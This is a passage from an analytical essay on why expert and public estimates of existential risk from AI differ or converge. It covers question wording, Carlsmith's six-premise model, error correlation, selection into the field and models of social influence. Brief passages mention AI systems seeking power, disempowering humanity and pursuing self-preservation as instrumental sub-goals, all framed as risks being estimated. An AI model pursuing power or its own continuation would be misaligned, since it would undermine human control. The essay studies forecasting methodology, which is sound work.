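The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found a far larger effect among the public. FRI first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten examples of known probabilities. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

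| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of about 600,000, or 13.3 in log odds. That is more than the 10.9 between the lowest quoted 2021 answer and Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

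FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about this. One thought the use of rare events as examples probably had more effect, and proposed giving some people examples of rare events as percentages and others examples of common events as odds. Another expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples, because people see odds in contexts like lotteries and percentages in contexts like elections.

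Estimates may depend on whether a question asks for odds or a percentage. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", so someone who wants to convey that a risk is tiny would choose a lower probability when answering in odds. Percentages also become awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. In a US survey that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, the most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Some people who answered 1% may have meant "almost certainly not" and chosen the lowest whole number above zero.

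Neither the answers given as percentages nor those given as odds are clearly people's true opinions. Avital Morris, writing with FRI, notes that people often treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Most of the public had probably never put a number on extinction risk before the survey, so their answers could easily change with the format of the question.

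An FRI employee said the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would transform the experts' estimates. FRI had tried the odds version only on the public.

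The 2020 survey is a weak test of whether the wording of a question affects safety researchers as much as the public. Its answer options began at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so respondents saw very small numbers before they answered, but their median was still 10%. The survey didn't mention lightning strikes as a comparison or ask for answers in odds, but an effect anywhere near as large as the public's seems unlikely.

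Question format also affects professionals' answers, though less. In the 2023 survey, some AI researchers named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others gave the probability that it would do so by certain years. The 50% point was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. Format may also have affected the audience estimates from the Harvard event, which were much higher than the AI researchers' estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists answer bands and an addition to the question's wording among the possible reasons for the difference.

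A question format that pushes everyone in the same direction can create agreement among people who have never heard one another's estimates. Round numbers have a similar effect. In the 2021 survey, where people could type anything, three respondents answered 10% to both questions. Two of them worked at FHI and may have influenced each other, but 10% is also an obvious choice for anyone who thinks the risk is fairly low and doesn't want to claim much precision.

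People who agree can therefore give different numbers because they read a question differently, and the answer options can lead people who disagree to give the same number. Survey organisers could measure these effects by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately, and by giving randomly chosen halves of the same group different answer formats. None of the 2020, 2021 and 2026 surveys used either method.

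## How much spread independent reasoning would produce

Knowing how much p(doom) estimates would differ if researchers had never heard one another's numbers would help us judge whether the actual estimates are surprisingly far apart or surprisingly close together. Nobody has run that experiment. Probability theory is a partial substitute, but it allows any spread from zero to many orders of magnitude, depending on how people reason and their starting assumptions.

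### When careful reasoners should agree

Two researchers who start with the same beliefs, see the same evidence and make no mistakes will arrive at the same probability even if they have never met, so independent reasoning need not produce any spread.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who have the same priors, meaning the same probabilities before they learn anything, but whose evidence differs. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

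Suppose two researchers both start with a 25% estimate of existential risk. One finds private evidence that triples her odds, which takes her to 50%. The other finds equally strong evidence in the opposite direction and drops to 10%. When they tell each other their new numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, and both researchers return to 25%. They agree through deference rather than conformity, because each treats the other's number as evidence.

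Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* also identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof of the theorem uses but his summary of the result leaves out. For instance, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each revises it by the standard rule for taking in new evidence.

AI safety researchers don't come close to meeting these conditions. They have different backgrounds, they often don't know one another's estimates, and few would call all their colleagues perfect reasoners, so it isn't surprising that they disagree. They could disagree because they have different priors, because some reason badly, or because they haven't talked, even if nobody had resisted pressure from the group.

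### Carlsmith's six premises

A more realistic benchmark starts from how someone might build an estimate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six together. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked for reviews of his draft, and twelve reviewers agreed to have their comments and numbers published.

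| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 10% | over 99% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% | 80% |
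| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 95% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | under 1% | 95% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% |

(For the last premise, the table omits one reviewer who gave far less than 0.1% but may have misread it. Nate Soares of MIRI merged several premises, so the table counts only his answer to the first.)

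Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Among the reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, 0.00002% (one in five million), and Soares gave the highest, over 77%. The median was about 3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from roughly 0.5% to 20%.

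Some reviewers disagreed sharply about the premises but reached the same total. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise 10% and the fourth 95%, while an anonymous software engineer gave them 90% and 10%, yet both put the overall risk at 2%. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that one had copied the other.

Disagreements can also cancel out within a single set of answers. In 2023, 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their median answers were higher than his on the first three premises, which concern whether people would build dangerous systems, and lower on the last three, which concern whether those systems would take over. Their medians for the first three multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%, and their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their median for the overall risk was 1%.

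### How disagreements multiply

Taking logarithms turns the product of six probabilities into a sum, which makes its spread easy to calculate. Suppose people's log probabilities have the same standard deviation, s, for each premise. If each person's answers on the six premises are independent of one another, the variances add up to 6s², so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of s√6, or about 2.45s.

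Suppose people typically differ from the median by a factor of 1.5 on each premise. Then s is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41, and the standard deviation for the product is 0.99, or a factor of 2.7. If the median is 25%, as in the 2026 survey, and the log probabilities follow a bell curve, the middle half of the estimates will run from 13% to 49%. The middle half of the survey's actual answers ran from 14% to 50%.

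The match is close, but the factor of 1.5 is only a guess. If people differed by a factor of 2 on each premise, the middle half would run from 8% to 79%, and the real answers would look suspiciously close together. So whether the 2026 spread is normal for independent reasoners depends on how much the survey respondents differ on each premise, which nobody has measured.

The calculation also assumes that people's judgments of different premises are unrelated, but someone who expects AI to be hard to control may also expect governments to respond badly. If judgments on any two premises have correlation r, the standard deviation for the product becomes s√(6(1 + 5r)), so even a modest correlation widens the spread a good deal.

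| Typical disagreement on each premise | Middle half if judgments are unrelated | Middle half if r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 16% to 39% | 13% to 48% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 13% to 49% | 9% to 68% |
| Factor of 2 | 8% to 79% | 4% to over 100% |

Nine reviewers gave a number for all six premises, and their answers give some idea of realistic values. Excluding Thorstad, whose answers are so low that they would dominate the result, the other eight typically differed by a factor of about 1.6 per premise. If each reviewer's judgments of the six premises had been unrelated, the logarithm of the product would have had a standard deviation of 1.2. It was 1.7, which is consistent with an average correlation of about 0.25 between premises. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers show this correlation most clearly, since he gave at least 75% to every premise.

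Eight people is a tiny sample, and they were not reasoning independently, since the draft they were commenting on gave Carlsmith's view. Of the eleven reviewers who gave a probability for the incentives premise, four chose 80%, the same as Carlsmith. That is a natural round number, but he may also have influenced them.

The model breaks down where the table has "over 100%". If six equally likely premises multiply to 25%, each has a probability of about 79%. Someone could easily think a premise was 1.5 times less likely than that, but not 1.5 times more likely, because that would be 119%. Large disagreements about likely premises can therefore only be downward. If people estimated risk by multiplying, the estimates of very worried people would bunch up below 100%, and those of unworried people would trail off towards zero.

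The cap also means that fairly small differences can produce the higher estimates, provided they are consistent across premises. Someone who gives every premise 72% ends up at 14%, and someone who gives every premise 89% ends up at 50%. The two would probably not feel very far apart discussing any single premise, but their estimates would fall at the lower and upper quartiles of the 2026 survey.

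Many people don't estimate risk by multiplying probabilities. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He worried that splitting an argument into many stages makes its conclusion seem too unlikely, which several critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. If he was right, anyone who used Carlsmith's method would have erred in the same direction, and this kind of error has no effect on the spread.

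### Errors that everyone shares

A simple model separates the errors that people share from the errors that they don't. In log odds, a person's estimate can be written as:

estimate = best answer + shared error + private error

Each researcher's estimate can be treated as the sum of a best answer, a shared error and a private error. The best answer is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the evidence available to the field. The best answer and the shared error are the same for everyone, so the spread of estimates depends only on the private errors, which differ from person to person.

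Suppose the best answer is 4%, but everyone in the field has absorbed an argument that makes them overstate the odds by a factor of eight. Odds of 1 to 24 become 1 to 3, or 25%. Private errors then scatter the estimates around 25%, so a survey would find the same median and spread as if 25% were the best answer. The shared error could just as well make everyone underestimate the risk.

Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers, suspected a shared error of this second kind. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he says that the way the report breaks down the risk may push Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards estimates that are too low. The report's premises are conditions for a catastrophe to occur, and Lifland would rather ask what has to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares objected similarly that survival is the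 outcome that needs many things to go right.

The choice between these two framings can change a risk estimate more than any single premise does. Someone who tends to answer "80%" whenever a step seems likely but not certain would put the risk at 26% if catastrophe requires six such steps, but at 74% if survival requires six, because survival would then have a 26% chance. A field could pick one of these framings without discussing it, and its members would still disagree about the individual steps.

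Carlsmith anticipated part of this problem. He warned that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less closely linked than they are. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the total. He tried a version with only three premises and others that asked about avoiding catastrophe, and all gave about the same figure. This is weak reassurance, because he had deliberately made his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it, and he expected this to distort his thinking in ways that were hard to correct.

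Private error is easier to observe. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind. That range spans 2.4 in log odds, more than the 1.8 between the lower and upper quartiles in 2026. If it covers about two standard deviations either side of his usual view, his standard deviation is 0.6. If everyone were equally changeable, such shifts would account for about a fifth of the variance in the 2026 survey. They would widen the spread slightly, but that extra width would not be a sign of independent thinking.

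### How many opinions 59 people amount to

Shared errors also limit how much a survey can reveal about the risk itself. Suppose n people each make an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If m people made entirely unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

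m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the 59 respondents of 2026 and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 59 divided by 18.4, or about three. Surveying more people would hardly raise this number, because it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. The 59 respondents would count as about nine people if the correlation were 0.1, and as two if it were 0.5.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, but a modest shared error would produce it. In the error model, ρ is the variance of the shared error divided by the total variance. The 2026 answers had a standard deviation of about 1.3 in log odds. If all of that is private error, a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.85 is enough to make ρ equal to 0.3. The whole field would then typically be off by a factor of about 2.3 in odds, which doesn't seem like a lot for a prediction about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can calculate the real ρ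 from the survey, because the shared error shifts every answer by the same amount and so can't be detected from the answers.

People who separately believe the same misleading paper make correlated errors, so a high ρ would not show that researchers conform. The effective number measures how much weight the group's average deserves, and it can be low even when researchers think for themselves.

### What happened in physics and climate science

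Physicists have had to deal with shared measurement errors, and unlike AI safety researchers, they have often found out later how large the errors were. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) describes a series of measurements of the speed of light. In 1935, Michelson, Pease and Pearson published a value of 299,774 km/s, give or take 6. Over the next six years, other physicists using different methods reported 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and in 1942 recommended 299,776, give or take 4.

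The true speed of light is about 17 km/s higher than the value Birge recommended. Measurements taken after 1947 clustered four standard deviations above his value, by his own estimate of the uncertainty.

In 1957, Birge noticed that eight earlier results from six investigators had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors should have allowed, something people could have spotted at the time. He explained that any precise experiment starts with faults that give strange results, and that the investigator looks for faults and fixes them until the result is close to the accepted value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. These physicists took real measurements and corrected real faults, but the accepted value influenced when they decided they had finished.

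Birge may have added to the problem himself. He split the 1935 data into good and bad observations and calculated the uncertainty from only the good ones. If he had used all of the data, the modern value would have been only 1.3 standard deviations away. Part of the correction then came from outside the field, when engineers working on radar navigation during the Second World War found that the official value gave them the wrong distances and that a higher one removed most of the discrepancy.

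Physicists have been too sure of themselves in other cases too. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that the stated uncertainties of past measurements and recommended values consistently understated the real errors. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the later values fell outside a range that should have missed only 2%. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the median share outside the range was 14%.

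Measurements of the speed of light suggest a test for other fields, which is to compare the spread between people's estimates with the uncertainty each person reports. If the estimates are much closer together than that uncertainty would predict, people have probably influenced one another. For p(doom), only Carlsmith has reported his uncertainty in detail. His estimate ranged from about 1% to 40% when he entered low and high values for all of his premises. If this range covers two standard deviations on either side of its middle, his standard deviation is about 1.05 in log odds, a little less than the 1.3 between respondents in 2026. The respondents therefore differ slightly more than his uncertainty would predict, so this test shows no sign of a bandwagon.

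The test is rough because it applies one person's uncertainty about a narrower question to 59 other people. If Carlsmith was as overconfident as the physicists, he understated his uncertainty, and the spread in 2026 might be smaller than independent reasoning would produce.

Climate scientists have shown the opposite pattern. In interviews, 14 climate experts gave median forecasts of 0.8°C to 1.8°C of warming between 2000 and 2050 under a moderate scenario. Some experts' middle ranges were so narrow that they didn't overlap. At least some of the experts must therefore have been overconfident, but they can't have been copying one another very closely.

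The same experts also gave probabilities for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Ten of the 14 gave more than a 17% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. Thirteen gave at least a 50% chance of a basic change in the state of the climate on a high-emissions path. By comparison, only a quarter of respondents in the 2026 survey gave 50% or more. But climate experts can draw on temperature records and well-tested physics, so one would expect them to agree more closely even without pressure to do so.

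### Are the estimates too close together?

Some people are struck by how little p(doom) estimates vary. One commenter in a forum discussion about social pressure in the field argued that the factors behind any such prediction vary by many orders of magnitude, so the estimates should too. Some people should say 1 in 20, others 1 in 1,000 and others 1 in a million. Yet the commenter hardly ever saw anyone give 0.1% or 0.001%, and suspected that people use 5% to mean "can't rule it out".

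The argument confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a researcher finds three accounts of how AI will develop equally plausible, and that these imply risks of 50%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The risks differ by more than four orders of magnitude, but the researcher's p(doom) is their average, about 17%. A more sceptical colleague who gives the first account a weight of only one in five would estimate about 10%. Both are extremely uncertain, but their estimates are close because the most alarming account contributes nearly all of the total. A person would have to be almost certain that this account is wrong to arrive at 0.001%.

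An overall estimate also sums the risks from several routes to catastrophe, such as war, misuse and loss of control. Multiplying uncertain numbers increases the relative spread, but adding them reduces it, because someone unusually worried about one route may be unusually relaxed about another. If people judged four equally likely routes separately, each with a standard deviation of 1 in log probability, the total would have a standard deviation of only about 0.6.

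So the narrow middle of the 2026 survey isn't suspicious in itself, but the objection is much stronger for the bottom of the range. Someone who thinks each of Carlsmith's six premises is about 32% likely, which is sceptical but not extreme, ends up with an overall risk of 0.1%. Four of his twelve reviewers put the overall risk below 1%, and seven put it below 5%. Some superforecasters in the persuasion tournament went many orders of magnitude lower.

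A bell curve in log odds fitted to the middle half of the 2026 answers would put about four of the 59 people below 5%, but nobody answered that low. Rounding could explain some of the shortfall, since a person who thinks the risk is 4% may well write 5%. The question also covered every cause and ran to 2100, whereas Carlsmith's premises described one route up to 2070, so the answers should have been higher. It would be harder to explain in these ways why nobody answered near 0.1%.

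Multiplying together the probabilities that each of the eight reviewers gave the premises produces estimates with a standard deviation of about 1.9 in log odds, compared with 1.3 for the survey. If the survey respondents would have differed as much as the reviewers had they never heard one another's views, then conformity has moved them about a third of the way towards a common estimate. But the reviewers included academics from outside the field, while the respondents lead work on existential risk. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand has much less reason to take up that work, so the survey may be missing low estimates because the people who hold them work on other things.

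## How selection shapes the range

People who think AI poses almost no risk to humanity are less likely to work on reducing that risk, attend a summit about it or answer a survey about it. Because of this selection, those who do may hold similar estimates without having influenced one another, just as professional basketball players are tall because teams select for height.

### A worked example

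Imagine 100,000 people who have each estimated the risk independently. Their median is 5%, the same as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and their mean is about 15%. Suppose the chance of joining the field rises in proportion to a person's estimate up to 20%, then levels off, because someone at 20% already has about as much reason to work on the problem as someone at 90%.

| Estimate | People | Chance of joining | Expected to join |
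|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| 90% | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |

About 820 people join, and as a group they look very different from the population they came from.

| Measure | Whole population | People who join |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 20% |
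| Mean | 15% | 33% |
| Share below 5% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Standard deviation in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
| Standard deviation in log odds | 3.0 | 1.5 |

In this example, the spread in log odds has halved even though nobody has changed their mind. An observer could easily mistake this for everyone having moved halfway towards a common estimate. In percentage points, the spread has grown slightly, because selection removed people whose estimates were clustered near zero.

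The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers had a standard deviation of about 1.9 in log odds, compared with 1.3 for the 2026 survey respondents. Applying the same rule to a bell curve as wide as the reviewers' estimates and centred on their median of 3% reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3. The match is this close only by luck, since the rule is invented, but selection could plausibly explain the whole difference without any conformity.

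To appear in a survey of leaders, people must join the field, rise in it, accept an invitation and fill in the form, and each step is a filter. Repeated filtering can remove almost all the low estimates while changing the average only slightly. If a second filter of the same shape acts on the 820, their mean estimate rises from 33% to 37%, but the share below 5% drops from 2.6% to about 0.1%. A random sample of 59 people would contain nobody below 5% about one time in five after the first filter, and more than nine times in ten after the second.

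### Two readings of a high average

In the comments under Carlsmith's report, people argued about how much weight the field's high estimates deserve. Bensinger complained that the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, although he believed that most specialists put it above 10%. He said that in a typical technical field it would be crazy to contradict the specialists without telling readers. Carlsmith replied that he didn't see AI safety researchers as comparable to the UN's climate panel, partly because selection into the field is so strong.

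Another commenter thought someone could believe the researchers were too worried without thinking the field was crazy. If worried people are more likely to join the field, the researchers' estimates need to be corrected for that, but the commenter said even the direction of the correction was unclear.

Suppose first that all 100,000 people in the worked example are estimating the same quantity, and that their errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. The best estimate is then the population's median of 5%. The people who join are no worse at reasoning than anyone else, but disproportionately many of them happened to guess too high. Their median of 20% overstates the odds almost fivefold, and an outsider should discount it.

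Now suppose that people differ in how well they reason. Say the best answer is 50%, a tenth of the population reaches it, and everyone else says 1%. With the same chances of joining, 200 of the good reasoners enter the field along with 90 of the others. The mean estimate is then 35% in the field and about 6% in the population. Someone who lowered the 35% to correct for selection would move further from the best answer.

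Those figures would be the same if the best answer were 1% and a tenth of the population were prone to alarm. So neither the averages nor the spread can show which reading is right. That requires separate evidence about who has better judgment.

There is little evidence on whether the people most worried about AI are better informed, and it conflicts. Field found that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could mean that better-informed people worry more, but the correlation would also appear if the concern came first, because people usually learn a subject's vocabulary after deciding that it deserves their time. The superforecasters who reviewed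 Carlsmith's report gave a median risk estimate of only 1%, though they had earned their reputation on much shorter-range questions.

### Who was missing from the 2026 survey

None of the 59 published answers from the 2026 summit was below 5%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less for extinction or extreme disempowerment. If the summit's respondents had been drawn at random from that group, the chance of all 59 falling above its lowest quarter would have been about one in 23 million.

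The missing people don't necessarily doubt that AGI is coming. Respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* gave a median best guess of 2032 for AGI, a year earlier than the summit's median, but only 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. The two surveys' questions have different deadlines, and the summit's included disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. Still, expecting AGI soon is evidently not enough to make someone as concerned as a typical summit attendee.

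The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. The critic who called the exercise an echo chamber associated the invited group with effective altruism and two shared offices, and guessed that it represents "maybe ~30%" of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

If this guess were right, the missing 70% would be a majority, so the survey would put no limits on the median of the whole field. The mean could be anywhere from 10%, if everyone missing said zero, to 80%, if everyone missing said 100%. But the critic didn't explain where the 30% came from, and "thinking" is hard to count.

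Another commenter listed the groups outside that cluster: MIRI, the people around PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of these five were decently represented. The commenter proposed a stricter test of whether the organisers had invited the few people in each group who disagree most with the consensus. The commenter didn't know the guest list but guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

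Underrepresenting these groups would move the results in different directions. MIRI staff gave very high estimates in 2021, so a shortage of people like them would lower the average and thin out the top of the range. Academics in Field's survey were much more likely than safety researchers to call the risks overstated, so a shortage of them would raise the average and thin out the bottom. The invitations may therefore have narrowed the range at both ends, whereas selection into the field as a whole mainly affects the low end.

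### The arguments that sceptics don't develop

Selection also affects which arguments get developed. Sempere quotes a member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who pointed out that a person whose first reaction is that the risk can't be more than one in a million is unlikely to spend years as a dissident in the field. The same is true of a neuroscientist who doubts that bigger models will produce the relevant abilities, or an engineer who finds progress slow.

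The forecaster expected that if these people were pressed for their reasons today, their arguments would probably be weak and the field would have good rebuttals. After years of work, their arguments might be much more competitive. The forecaster compared the situation to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of Christianity far outnumber full-time opponents, so the balance of argument looks lopsided even to a fair-minded reader.

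Independent thinkers can end up sharing an error this way. A newcomer who reads everything available and ignores what colleagues believe will still find a detailed case for concern and only scattered objections to it. The forecaster conceded that the same would be true of a correct theory in its early days, when few outsiders have studied it. The imbalance means that the field's arguments seeming to win is weaker evidence that they are right, but it is not evidence that their conclusion is false.

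### Sceptics who decline to give a number

Some sceptics are missing from lists of estimates because they have none. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people should think of AI as a "normal technology", reject assigning probabilities to existential risk altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related objection in *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, a Bulgarian news article from Vesti.bg on how AI might kill everyone. She says that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they will resemble religious ones.

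Some researchers describe the risk in words instead of giving a number. In Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, the Swedish computer scientist Fredrik Heintz calls the risk low but says that nobody can rule it out. That could mean 3% or 0.001%, so anyone compiling numerical estimates will probably leave him out.

The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had the same problem when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate. An average of the numbers would leave out everyone in the third group while counting the three professors.

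Researchers who refuse to give a number may still think the risk is high. Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), but nobody would count him as a sceptic. Compilers list a figure for him anyway because his pessimism is so well known, but they rarely do this for less prominent researchers who find the question meaningless.

The refusals also affect surveys. Scientific American reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers because of how its organisers framed the questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended asking about existential risk. She said it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider it a concern, and that at least one survey should find out.

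In April 2026, Nature ran an article by Elizabeth Gibney on whether the growing warnings of AI doom are realistic. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), she drew on a study in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London ran the study. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that forecasting questions hide the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' opinions, so instead of asking for probabilities they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

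Of the 3,718 people who answered that question, 3.4% (about 126) named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 1% named disempowerment. Some answers fell into more than one category, so at most about 8% of respondents named any of these three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. The 3.4% is therefore compatible with the median of 5% in the 2023 survey, and it doesn't show how far apart researchers' probabilities are.

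The London survey also has selection problems. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers. Of these, 7.6% started the questionnaire and about 4% ended up in the final data. O'Donovan and colleagues expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the share naming existential risk, since both people who fear AI and people tired of hearing about doom had a reason to respond.

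Even so, the answers suggest that the safety field may recruit from a small pool. If it drew mainly on people whose greatest worry is existential risk, that pool would be roughly one AI researcher in thirty. This worry is also more common among researchers who consider AGI inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't consider it inevitable. Recruits from this pool would probably agree about both the prospects for AGI and the danger before they had met anyone in the field.

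## What discussion and social influence do to spread

People who join the field start hearing what their colleagues think. The argument from spread relies on the assumption that conformity would draw researchers' estimates together, but that depends largely on whom each person listens to.

### When everyone listens to everyone

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members keep replacing their opinions with a weighted average of the whole group's opinions. If xⱼ(t) is person j's estimate in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives it, then person i's next estimate is

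xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

Each person's weights add up to one and stay the same from round to round. If everyone gives some weight to their own estimate, and everyone influences everyone else directly or through other people, the estimates always converge on a single number, however far apart they began.

In a hypothetical group of seven researchers, the initial risk estimates are 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 60%, 75% and 90%, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. If each researcher gives all seven estimates equal weight, they all reach 40% in one round. Even if each moves only a fifth of the way to the group's mean in every round, the standard deviation falls to about 10 points after five rounds and 3 after ten.

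The weights determine which estimate the group settles on. Suppose everyone gives half of their weight to one prominent researcher and divides the other half equally among all seven. The group settles on 65% if the prominent researcher is the one who started at 90%, and on about 23% if it is the one who started at 5%.

If AI safety researchers behaved like DeGroot's group, it would be hard to explain why they still disagree. If each of them moved a tenth of the way to the field's mean in log odds every year, their standard deviation would fall to 35% of its original value after ten years. To end at 1.3, as in the 2026 survey, it would have had to start at 3.7, about twice the figure for Carlsmith's reviewers.

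But the model leaves out anything new that people learn. Suppose researchers move a fifth of the way to the mean every year, while new reading and experience also shift their estimates independently, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in log odds. The standard deviation of their estimates would stay at 1.3. A shift of 0.78 multiplies or divides someone's odds by about 2.2, which is a lot for one year, though Carlsmith's estimate varied almost that much with his mood. So a field can keep a wide spread even if everyone in it is constantly drifting towards the average.

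### When people listen only to those nearby

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a different rule, which they called bounded confidence. In each round, people average their own estimate with every estimate within a fixed distance of it and ignore the rest. The following example applies this rule to the same seven researchers, with a limit of 20 percentage points.

| Start | After one round | After two rounds |
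|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.75% | 13.75% |
| 10% | 13.75% | 13.75% |
| 15% | 13.75% | 13.75% |
| 25% | 13.75% | 13.75% |
| 60% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 75% |
| Standard deviation: 32 points | 31 points | 30 points |

The four researchers with the lowest estimates are all within 20 points of one another, so they agree at once. The researchers at 60% and 90% are too far apart to listen to each other at first, but both listen to the one at 75%. After one round those two are 15 points apart, and in the next round all three meet at 75%. Nothing changes after that, because the two groups are 61 points apart.

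Everyone in this example followed the people around them, which reduced seven opinions to two, but the standard deviation fell by less than two points. In log odds it fell a bit more, from about 1.7 to 1.5.

Conformity within each group can do little to reduce the overall spread because most of the disagreement was between the two groups from the start. The variance of the original estimates is 1,014, of which 919 comes from the difference between the groups' means. Only 96 comes from differences within the groups, and that is the most that conformity within them can remove. A survey's standard deviation is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of conformity, which would show up as clumps of similar answers with gaps between them.

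The result depends on the limit. If the seven listen to anyone within 40 points, they all end up at about 39% after five rounds. The example also begins with a gap between 25% and 60%, which makes a split easy, and real people don't stop listening at an exact distance. But it still shows that the first step of the argument from spread can fail, because conformity forces estimates together only if people are influenced by those who disagree with them a lot.

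### What happens when people see one another's guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, measured how much people change their estimates when they see those of others. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zürich and split them into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how long the Swiss–Italian border is and how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times.

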